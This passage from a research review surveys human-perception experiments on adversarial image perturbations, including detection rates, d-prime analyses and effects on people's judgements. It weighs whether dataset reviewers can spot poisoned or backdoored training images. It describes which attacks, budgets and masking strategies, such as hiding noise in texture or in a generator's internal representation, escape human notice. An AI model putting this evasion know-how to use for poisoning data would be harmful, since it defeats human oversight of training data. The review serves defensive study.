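The 2020 version replaced the standard deviation with the ratio in the bottom row, calculated over all ten perturbations. The 3-norm again had the lowest ratio for the macaw (11.9) and the cat (11.2), but for the panda L-infinity had a lower ratio than the 3-norm (14 against 17.8). The 1-norm ratios were in the tens of thousands. The table gives 499,559 for the macaw, but the neighbouring entries imply about 49,560, so the printed figure probably has an extra digit. The panda's 3-norm ratio is much higher than 3.3 mainly because it includes changes to a single colour value of a single pixel. Participants gave up in about half of the trials with those changes, and the medians exclude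 the trials they gave up on.

### How much the original helps

These thresholds are probably lower than a dataset reviewer's. The participants knew that a change was coming, watched it grow and could return to the original at any time. A reviewer who sees only the finished picture may never notice a slight loss of contrast across the whole image, however many steps produced it. The study also used only three photographs, which Sen and colleagues list among its limitations.

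The method also cannot separate what people see from how sure they want to be before they submit. The picture changed in every trial, so we don't know how often participants would have reported a change that wasn't there. This weakens individual thresholds more than comparisons between them, because the same 42 people judged every perturbation and a cautious person is presumably cautious throughout. Key presses were also imprecise. Even for the sudden noise at step 20, Sen and colleagues had to accept answers two steps off in either direction. A two-step error matters for a threshold of 4, but not for the difference between 62 and 37.

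Sen and colleagues expected people to spot changes around the cat's eyes sooner because people look there. But the altered pixels around the eyes also lie close together, and a coarse patch is easier to see than scattered specks. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Everyone also went through the trials in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected some thresholds. Despite both problems, the results still count against p-norms as a measure of what people notice, unless order effects account for nearly all of the difference between 62 and 37.

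No later study appears to have repeated this procedure with new participants, but an earlier experiment used the same logic with tighter controls. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested which models of vision best predict the changes people notice. For each model and each of six photographs, they computed the distortions that should be easiest and hardest to see, and scaled both by L2 length. If the L2 norm predicted visibility, people would detect every distortion at the same length.

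Observers saw the original and the distorted picture on a calibrated screen for one second each, in random order, with a half-second blank in between. They then had to say which was more distorted. They did this 120 times for each distortion while its strength varied. The threshold was the strength at which they answered correctly 75% of the time. Because observers had to choose one of the two pictures, reluctance to report a change could not raise their thresholds.

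Thresholds differed clearly between distortions. A simple model of early visual processing, which adjusts its response to local brightness and contrast, predicted them best. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), a later paper on the same method, reports that the human judgements "varied substantially". So the L2 norm fails to match human judgement even without crowd workers, uncontrolled screens or arrow keys. But Berardino and colleagues' observers also saw the original, though only for a second.

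### Small norms that change what people see

Sharif and colleagues looked for pictures that are close to their originals under a norm but look like something else to people. They used 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits from MNIST and 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR10, which show ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each norm, one group of participants named unaltered pictures. A second group named versions altered to fool a classifier while staying as similar as possible to the originals. A third group named versions altered by about the same amount, but in ways meant to mislead people too.

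For L0, a team member edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, using the classifier's answer as feedback, and changed an average of 35 pixels per digit, or about 4.5%. For L2 and L-infinity, a program made both sets of altered pictures, aiming for high structural similarity to the original in one set and low similarity in the other. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

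| Norm and size of change | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to look similar | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | Thumbnails | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | Thumbnails | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues' study had 399 participants, as the final version of the paper states, although the conference abstract gives 299. The group sizes add up to 399, with 201 people for L0 (73, 59 and 69), 99 for L2 (25, 38 and 36) and 99 for L-infinity (36, 31 and 32). The lower figure was already in the abstract of the first draft from February 2018, so the abstract was probably never updated.

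The hand-edited digits were the most effective. By majority vote, none kept its original label, and participants were nearly as confident about them as about the unaltered digits. They were much less confident about the thumbnails, so many of those pictures had probably become hard to make out rather than convincing as something else.

The limits for the thumbnails were generous. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual budget for poisoned images. An L2 norm of 6, spread over the 3,072 values of a thumbnail, means a typical change of about 28 steps per value. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 1.7. Sharif and colleagues found no established L2 limit in the literature and chose 6 by trial. They concede that people may be impossible to mislead under lower limits, though such limits might also stop the attacks on classifiers from working.

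Small pictures also make it easier to change what people see. A cat's ear may cover only a handful of pixels in a thumbnail, so a few strong changes can remove it, but it covers hundreds in a normal photograph. Sen and colleagues object that people may notice an alteration to a normal-sized picture long before they would misname its content. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that naming is only a stand-in for similarity. They took the 89% for similar-looking thumbnails as support for treating an L2 norm of 6 as imperceptible, but people can correctly name a ship through noise they clearly see.

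### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because shifts and rotations can produce a large norm without a noticeable difference. It is not sufficient because people read the edited digits as other digits, even though they were close in norm to the originals. Each claim needs only one counterexample, so building the images to mislead does not weaken the conclusion. But it does mean that the 3% and 36% figures do not estimate how often an ordinary attack changes what people see. The similar-looking versions are better evidence on that, and most people still named those correctly.

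An attacker who relies on the norm for stealth needs sufficiency, meaning that every perturbation within the limit goes unnoticed. Otherwise the attacker has to check the pictures some other way. A defender who prepares only for perturbations within the limit needs necessity, meaning that no perturbation outside it goes unnoticed. If that doesn't hold, the defender will miss attacks such as the small box on Sen and colleagues' cat.

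Combining several measures doesn't necessarily help. If a picture must score well on all of them, the test rejects a harmless shift that scores badly on just one. If it only has to score well on one, the test accepts a misleading picture that scores well on any of them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a reason to doubt that anyone will find a simple formula to replace the norms. They call a distance *aligned* if every picture with the same content as a given picture is closer to it than any picture with different content. With such a distance, copying the label of a new picture's nearest labelled neighbour would always give the right answer, so building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The argument is about what a picture shows, and a formula that predicts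 only whether people notice a change might be easier to find.

Researchers used norms anyway, partly because they are convenient to implement and study mathematically, according to Goodfellow. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the L-infinity norm as a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" and considers the question of little practical importance. According to Sen and colleagues, many researchers admit that such measures are mainly a mathematical convenience and may not match perception, yet many papers still assume a match without checking it. Their survey included 27 papers that used pixel norms, each with more than 100 citations. Half of these papers simply followed earlier work, which makes the norms look better tested than they are.

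Not everyone thinks the mismatch is large in practice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) cites Sharif and colleagues' study, but depicts the usual L2 and L-infinity limits as lying almost entirely within the set of changes that people cannot perceive. In the paper's view, the main problem with these limits is that they exclude other imperceptible changes. It therefore accepts Sharif and colleagues' conclusion that a small norm is not necessary for perceptual similarity, but mostly sets aside their conclusion that it is not sufficient. The panda image that people recognised as altered at 4/255 counts against this, though those participants could look back at the original.

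### Later tests of whether the content survives

Tramèr and colleagues ran a different version of the digit experiment. For each norm, they altered 100 MNIST digits with a program that moved each digit towards a similar-looking example of another digit, and they also edited some by hand. Forty people then named the altered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

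| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

This confirms Sharif and colleagues' finding for L0 and extends it to L-infinity on digits. The gap between 37% and 88% also shows that the result depends heavily on who looks for the counterexample. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original answer after the digit had changed. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that a change of that size doesn't alter which digit the image shows.

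A limit of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, far more than a poisoner would call imperceptible. For full-sized photographs, Tramèr and colleagues offer an illustration, not an experiment. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and set the result beside the original photograph with random noise of the same norm added. They describe the noise as imperceptible. The same kind of replacement is possible in any picture with a small main object, because covering the object changes few pixels.

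*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR10 test pictures and collected the 2,629 that their best classifier got wrong. Three people labelled these altered pictures and then the originals. They got about 64% of the altered pictures right, an average accuracy 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered pictures, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

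So even a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a thumbnail shows. But the three raters were members of the research team, and they saw only pictures that had already fooled a classifier trained to resist such attacks. Fooling such a classifier often requires adding or removing something that people also recognise, such as the outline of an animal. Sharif and colleagues' classifiers had similar training. Perturbations aimed at an ordinary model can succeed without such changes, so 7% is probably too high for them.

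## Experiments in which people are asked to pick out perturbed images

A dataset reviewer looks at one image after another and decides whether anything is wrong, without needing to find the exact step at which a change becomes noticeable. Two recent studies gave people roughly this task, and their results seem to conflict. In Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, participants spotted over 80% of the photographs perturbed at 8/255. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report that people spotted only 27.4% at the same budget and 42% at 16/255.

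Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person judged 50 images of 224 by 224 pixels, made from ten bird photographs. Each photograph appeared once unaltered and once at each of four perturbation sizes: 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants noticed the perturbation in most of the images at 4/255 and above, but missed it in nearly all of those at 1/255.

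Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao behind the colour-difference attacks) tested their own attack, M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that a vision-language model describes it as something else. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups, but the paper doesn't give the size of the groups.

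### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The percentages so far are *hit rates*, the share of altered images that people call altered. A hit rate alone is weak evidence of what people can see, since anyone who calls every image altered scores 100%. We also need the *false-alarm rate*, the share of unaltered images that people call altered.

Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression that something is wrong, and that the viewer says "perturbed" when this impression passes a personal threshold. The impression varies from image to image, but it is stronger on average for perturbed images. *d-prime* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

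$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. If people can't tell the two kinds of image apart, $H$ equals $F$ and d-prime is zero. A more cautious viewer has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but the same d-prime.

For M-Attack-V2, the false-alarm rate follows from how often people correctly called unaltered images clean:

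| | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images called perturbed ($H$) | 27.4% | 42% |
| Unaltered images called clean | 93.1% | 98% |
| Unaltered images called perturbed ($F$) | 6.9% | 2% |
| $z(H)$ | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| $z(F)$ | −1.48 | −2.05 |
| **d-prime** | **0.88** | **1.85** |

People could tell perturbed images from clean ones at both budgets, and fairly well at 16/255, but they were reluctant to answer "perturbed". With a neutral threshold, halfway between the averages for clean and perturbed images, the same d-prime would give a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 33% at 8/255. At 16/255, the rates would be 82% and 18%.

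Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of their images at 16/255 pass a human check even when people know to look for perturbations. The conclusion is correct for these participants, but it doesn't mean 58% of the images were indistinguishable from clean ones.

The averages could also mean that some perturbations were obvious and the rest invisible, and that participants occasionally flagged an image at random. In that case, the share of visible perturbations would be $(H-F)/(1-F)$, or 22% at 8/255 and 41% at 16/255. Both readings may be partly true, since the same noise is easier to see in a sky than in grass. Hit rates for individual images would help to tell them apart, but the paper reports only averages. The difference matters because attackers could use only the images that nobody spots, if such images exist.

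A high threshold is also reasonable for a reviewer. Suppose 100 images in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned with a perturbation of 8/255, and the reviewer performs like these participants. The reviewer would flag about 27 of the poisoned images and about 680 of the others, so only one flagged image in 26 would be poisoned. With the neutral threshold, the reviewer would catch about 67 poisoned images but also flag about 3,300 harmless ones.

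Redgrave and Czajka report the false-alarm rate only as a point on a graph. A hit rate of 80% could mean very different things depending on that rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d-prime at a hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 48% | 0.9 |

Participants would have had to call 48% of the unaltered birds perturbed to be no better at telling the images apart than the people who judged M-Attack-V2 at 8/255. This is very unlikely, because they almost always took the images at 1/255 for clean and can hardly have been more suspicious of the unaltered ones. If the false-alarm rate was 20% or less, d-prime was at least 1.7, about twice the figure for M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 and close to its figure at 16/255. A lower threshold therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the perturbations in the bird photographs were probably easier to see.

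### Why the birds may have been easier

The procedures differed in several ways that would have helped the people looking at birds. Redgrave and Czajka showed them an example at 8/255 to teach them what to look for, and one at 1/255 to warn them that some cases would be hard. Zhao and colleagues don't mention showing any examples.

The bird survey also showed every photograph five times, so someone who had already seen a cleaner version of a photograph could compare the two from memory. This makes the test more like a side-by-side comparison.

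Four fifths of the bird images were perturbed, compared with half in the other study. People usually say "perturbed" more readily when they see many perturbed images, which would raise both hits and false alarms without changing d-prime. The effect may have been small here, because people mostly judged images at 1/255 to be clean. Only 40% of the images had perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255, the two levels people usually noticed.

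The subjects of the photographs probably mattered too. Birds often appear against sky, water or blurred leaves, and these smooth backgrounds do little to mask noise. Zhao and colleagues used pictures of more varied subjects, taken from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

Finally, the attacks differed. M-Attack-V2 doesn't use its whole budget. At 8/255, its reported L2 figure of 0.025 appears to be a typical change per value on the 0-to-1 scale, which would be about 6.4 of the 8 allowed steps. Redgrave and Czajka computed their perturbations against two image classifiers, but they don't describe the patterns or report how much of the budget the perturbations used.

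No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Still, the results show that it is too general to say either that people notice a perturbation of 8/255 or that they don't.

### Different patterns at the same budget

A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares attack patterns more directly. Ten people each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They mistakenly believed that exactly half were perturbed and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed.

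| Attack | Share selected as perturbed | Typical change per value, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 |

The right-hand column converts the paper's L2 figures, again assuming that they are averages per value. Everyone had to choose 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four shares would average exactly 50% whether the perturbations were all glaring or all invisible. The shares therefore rank the attacks but are not detection rates. The ranking doesn't follow the size of the change. SSA-CWA changed the pictures slightly more than AnyAttack did, but people picked its pictures far less often. M-Attack-V2 made larger changes than M-Attack, but people picked its pictures about as often.

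The side-by-side test in *IAP* compared two patch attacks and found an even larger contrast. All participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. In ten pairs per attack, they correctly identified 94.5% of the patches made with the comparison attack, MPGD, but only 4.2% of those made with IAP, which chooses the patch's position and pattern to make it less visible.

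The 4.2% figure overstates how well the patches were hidden, because participants could answer that both pictures looked clean or that both looked altered. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing alone would have given 50%. The result shows that people seldom felt sure enough to say that one particular picture was altered, but it doesn't show that they would have performed at chance level in a forced choice.

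Image size also matters. In a test with 30 people, *GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes an attack that changes individual pixels, found perturbations easier to detect in CIFAR10 thumbnails than in larger ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that software has to enlarge a 32-pixel thumbnail for viewing, which makes the speckle coarser.

### Hiding noise in texture

An older experiment tested whether noise is harder to see in busy parts of a picture. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, started with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which repeatedly nudges all pixel values in the direction that brings the classifier closer to a chosen wrong answer. Their own version, EbIM, makes these changes only where the surroundings are complex enough. To measure complexity, they sort the grey values around each pixel into bins and compute the entropy:

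$$S = -\sum_{p} p\log p$$

Here $p$ is the share of neighbouring pixels in each bin. Entropy is near zero in a patch of even sky, where the pixels fall into one or two bins, and high in gravel, where they fill many. EbIM does not perturb pixels below a certain entropy.

An attack restricted to part of an image has to change the pixels there more. In one demonstration, which used random masks instead of entropy-based ones, the attack took 14 rounds to succeed at 43% of full strength across the image and 86 rounds at 4%.

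Göpfert and colleagues took 80 photographs and made BIM and EbIM versions of each. Each version had to make the classifier Inception V3 give a wrong answer with 99% certainty, with practically no limit on the size of the change. Thirty-five people then saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different" for every pair. A third of the pairs showed the original next to itself, a third next to the BIM version and a third next to the EbIM version.

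Participants almost always recognised the identical pairs. They called the BIM pairs identical less than half of the time and the EbIM pairs identical more than half of the time, a very large difference (2.29 standard deviations). This is good evidence for masking, because participants looked directly for differences and both attacks reached the same certainty.

Participants sometimes saw the EbIM changes, even in textured regions, although Göpfert and colleagues call them "imperceptible even to an astute observer". Participants called EbIM pairs identical less often than truly identical pairs, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Göpfert and colleagues also note faint artifacts around sharp edges.

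*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs portraits so that others can't use them to teach an image generator a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers looked at 30 pairs of original and perturbed portraits at each perturbation budget and could answer "first", "second" or "the same". They picked the perturbed portrait in 35% of cases at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. These rates are hard to interpret because the study included no identical pairs, so it didn't measure how often volunteers would pick a portrait when there was no difference.

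The paper treats 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers. But people who see no difference don't choose among the three at random. They can say "the same", which was always wrong, and score 0%. To find out whether anyone saw the perturbations at 4/255, we would have to know how often people picked the wrong portrait, but the paper reports only the total of all errors. If they picked the right portrait 35% of the time and the wrong one equally often, they were guessing. If they picked the wrong one only 10% of the time, many of them had seen something. The results for the two larger budgets are clearer. At 8/255, people found the perturbed portrait in most cases, even though they could have answered "the same".

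### Altered faces

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested four attacks that stop a face recognition system from matching two photographs of the same person. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge ten faces each. The workers first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. They then answered that each face was digitally altered, that it was not, or that they could not tell. Eleven people judged each face, and the most common answer counted as the verdict. "Human accuracy" is the share of correct verdicts over 100 faces.

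| Attack | L2 budget | Average L2 change | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12 | 4.7 | 47% |
| NES | 20 | 5.9 | 60% |
| NES | 25 | 6.6 | 68% |
| NES | 50 | 9.1 | 82% |
| Bandits | 20 | 6.7 | 54% |
| SimBA | 20 | 4.8 | 59% |
| Square | 12 | 8.5 | 71% |
| Square | 20 | 15.0 | 97% |

Larger changes were generally easier to spot. Square stood out partly because it always uses its full budget, while the other attacks can stop as soon as they succeed. None of the four attacks both succeeded every time and escaped notice. Accuracy was 68% for NES at a budget of 25 and 54% for Bandits at 20, although their average changes were nearly the same size. This suggests that the pattern of the changes also matters, but each percentage is based on only 100 faces, so the difference could partly be chance. Accuracy for Square even dropped from 71% to 60% when the budget rose from 12 to 14, then rose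 to 95% at 16.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues compare these figures with a guessing level of 50% and describe NES and Bandits at a budget of 12 as indistinguishable from guessing. However, human accuracy pools altered and unaltered faces, so it can't distinguish people who fail to see a change from people who are reluctant to report one. The M-Attack-V2 participants at 8/255 would have scored just 60% on this measure, despite a d-prime of 0.88. Taking a majority vote, by contrast, raises the score. If each of 11 people independently has a 60% chance of being right and nobody says "can't tell", the majority will be right about 75% of the time. A panel's 97% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a single reviewer would do as well.

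The workers caught more of the attacks on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, a smooth surface that masks little.

### A test at chance level

One recent experiment avoided the problem of cautious answers by making people choose, and still found no sign that they can spot the altered images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on developers who enlarge a small training set with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack plants a *trigger* in some of these pictures, a pattern that makes the trained model misbehave whenever it appears in an input. Twenty people were told what such triggers typically look like and had to pick the poisoned picture from groups of five, with 200 groups for each of three datasets.

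Random guessing gives 20% correct answers, and the participants got 19.2%, 19.6% and 20.6%. They had to choose an image and couldn't answer "clean" or "not sure", so even a weak impression of which one was perturbed would have raised the result above 20%. A result of 22%, for example, would have corresponded to a d-prime of only about 0.09.

This is the best result for an attacker among these studies, but it doesn't test pixel limits, because the attack instead limits changes to the generator's internal representation of the picture. The generator then redraws the image from that representation, so the trigger can appear as slightly different fur or shading, which looks like the generator's other output. The briefing may also have led people to look for the wrong thing, since a typical trigger is a visible patch or overlay. The experiment shows that people who know the usual signs can miss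 this trigger. It doesn't test whether they could learn to recognise it after seeing a few examples, as participants in the bird survey did with the perturbations they were shown.

Göpfert and colleagues note that people quickly learn the typical patterns of an attack after seeing several examples. Reviewers who find one poison may therefore get better at finding the rest.

### People who are not looking for perturbations

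In all the detection tests so far, participants knew that some of the pictures were altered or that they had to look for differences, as do participants in *SCOOTER* (2025), which asks people to rate how modified an image looks. Someone checking whether a photograph shows a frog is not looking for alterations.

The experiment in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary annotation work. Some developers improve image generators by showing people two generated pictures and training the model on which one they prefer. Duan and colleagues perturbed one picture in each pair at 8/255. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs, first for preference and then for anything anomalous. They flagged one pair in their combined verdict and between one and nine individually.

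A comparison set of 120 pairs used pictures without such a perturbation. The annotators' combined verdict flagged none of these pairs, and individual annotators flagged between zero and six. Annotators were thus hardly more suspicious of the perturbed pictures than of the others. But they were answering an explicit audit question, and the article doesn't give its wording. People could answer "Does anything look odd?" quite differently from "Has someone tampered with this?" Generated pictures also tend to contain odd details, which may make people more tolerant. Duan and colleagues describe the study as small and its evidence as limited.

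*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) comes closest to comparing what people notice before and after they are asked to look for attacked images, although it studies a different kind of attack. An image-scaling attack hides a second picture that appears only when software shrinks the image, and it often leaves visible specks in the full-sized version. Participants first answered a general question about what was wrong with a set of training images. Most found some problem, but only two named tampering and five mentioned noise. When they were later asked in a quiz to pick out the attacked images, they marked 57% of those and 37% of the harmless ones.

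These percentages give a d-prime of about 0.5, lower than for M-Attack-V2 at either budget, even though the hit rate is higher. The paper suggests that participants raised false alarms because they expected an attack. The first question had already hinted that something was wrong, so even these participants had some reason to be suspicious.

A proper test would mix perturbed and unaltered images into a normal labelling job, without mentioning attacks, and count how often people report or reject each kind. The researchers would ask the same people to look for perturbations only afterwards. None of these studies did that, so hit rates from participants who were looking for perturbations are best read as likely upper limits for an unsuspecting reviewer who sees the same images under the same conditions.

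## Experiments on whether perturbations change what people see

Noise that makes a classifier label a cat as a dog might also make the cat look slightly more like a dog to people, so some annotators might mislabel it without noticing anything odd about the picture. People misnamed thumbnails in Sharif and colleagues' study, but those changes were large and meant to mislead people, so the result doesn't show whether this happens. In other experiments, some perturbations designed to fool models did sway people. The size of the effect varies widely with the perturbation and the question people have to answer.

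### Very short glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed immediately by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered images, so a small extra effect is easier to measure.

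Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten classifiers at once. They gave each classifier an extra first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations had an L-infinity norm of 32/255, four times the usual limit for poisoned images. The researchers chose this size to be noticeable but too small to change what someone with unlimited time would call the object.

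Noise this strong could cause errors just by making images harder to make out. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. People made more errors when the perturbation was upright. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Participants sorted up to three pairs of classes, and Elsayed and colleagues found lower accuracy with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases.

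In another condition, neither option was correct. People might see an airplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted class more often than chance, so the noise did more than degrade the image. The perturbation budget here was even larger, at 40/255.

Haste may not be the only cause of the errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with new participants and no time limit, people still misnamed 13.5% of the perturbed images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suggest that upright perturbations may cover details that distinguish cats from dogs, while upside-down ones fall elsewhere.

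### Two altered pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments used perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose which looked more like a given object. Both versions showed the same thing, so participants couldn't answer just by identifying it. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants, and guessing would give 50%.

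| Two versions of the same photograph | Example question | Choices that matched the models' preference |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, pushed towards "cat" or away from it | Which looks more like a cat? | 53–55% |
| Another object, pushed towards "cat" or with that perturbation mirrored | Which looks more like a cat? | 55–57% |
| Another object, pushed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (or a truck?) | 55–57% |

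The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for all four budgets together. The effect grew with the budget but was already detectable at 2/255, where people in the third experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

For a choice between two pictures, d-prime is √2 times $z$ of the share of predicted choices, which gives about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. Each person judged 96 pairs, not counting attention checks. If these were split evenly between the budgets, the average person at 2/255 chose the predicted picture about 12.5 times out of 24, compared with 12 expected by chance. Detecting an effect this small takes hundreds of participants.

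Each experiment has a weakness that another one addresses. In the first, people might have picked the sharper cat. In the second, the mirrored perturbation rules out differences in overall strength, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, so a separate control was needed to show that people weren't choosing because of the distortion. The third is the most convincing, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, which a general preference for sharp or clean pictures can't explain. However, the question was strange, since participants might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

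These experiments did not measure whether participants noticed the perturbations, so they don't show that people were influenced by something they couldn't see. Even a swing of two steps either side of mid-grey has a contrast of about 3.4%, which is above the laboratory threshold for a well-placed pattern, and the two versions could differ by up to four steps. Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had more influence. This would fit an influence that doesn't depend on noticing, but they measured conspicuousness with a variant of SSIM, not people's reports.

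The perturbations may also have been unusually good at swaying people. Veerabadran and colleagues designed them to keep working after rotation, shifting and resizing, to suit different screens. This probably favours coarse patterns over the fine speckle of many other attacks. The perturbations' effect also depended on the model used to make them. In a further experiment at 16/255, people chose perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly, over those from convolutional networks in 60–63% of cases. The preferred perturbations contained more edges.

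### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had misclassified images. Their first experiment used 48 synthetic patterns that the classifier AlexNet had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants picked AlexNet's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. In seven more experiments, people also did better than chance with altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner and objects with misleading textures.

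Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine than the original headline figures suggest. In the experiments with 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But participants counted as agreeing if they matched the machine on just two of 48 images, and by the same method 45% of blindfolded people would have counted too. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. For the altered digits, the average was 16%, compared with 11% expected by chance.

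Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test with more plausible wrong answers. The classifier had labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement with the classifier was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out random labels that didn't fit.

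This work provides little evidence about unnoticed perturbations, since most of the patterns were plainly visible. In the digit experiment, participants weren't allowed to give the digit's original identity. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda image, which a classifier labeled a gibbon. They also distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. The distinction also applies to the omelette images, because someone can find one more cat-like than the other and still label both "omelette".

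### Perturbations that add recognisable features

Perturbations have much larger effects when they come from *robust* models, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small changes are less likely to cause them to make errors. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people named that one 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

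Perturbations from an ordinary model had almost no such effect at the same budget. Results were much the same at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time does not explain the effect. A perturbation from a robust model may make a dog look like a cat by adding parts of a cat to the image.

Gaziv and colleagues call a norm of 30 low because random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising objects, and because two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. It is high by the standards of data poisoning, about two and a half times the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows for images of this size. A norm of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps per value on the 0–255 scale. The experiment measured what people called the animals, not whether they noticed the alterations.

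Robust models are still an unreliable guide to human judgement. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers strongly disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, no better than chance. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Although robust models can find changes that sway people, as Gaziv and colleagues showed, they can also be confident about a category that people don't see.

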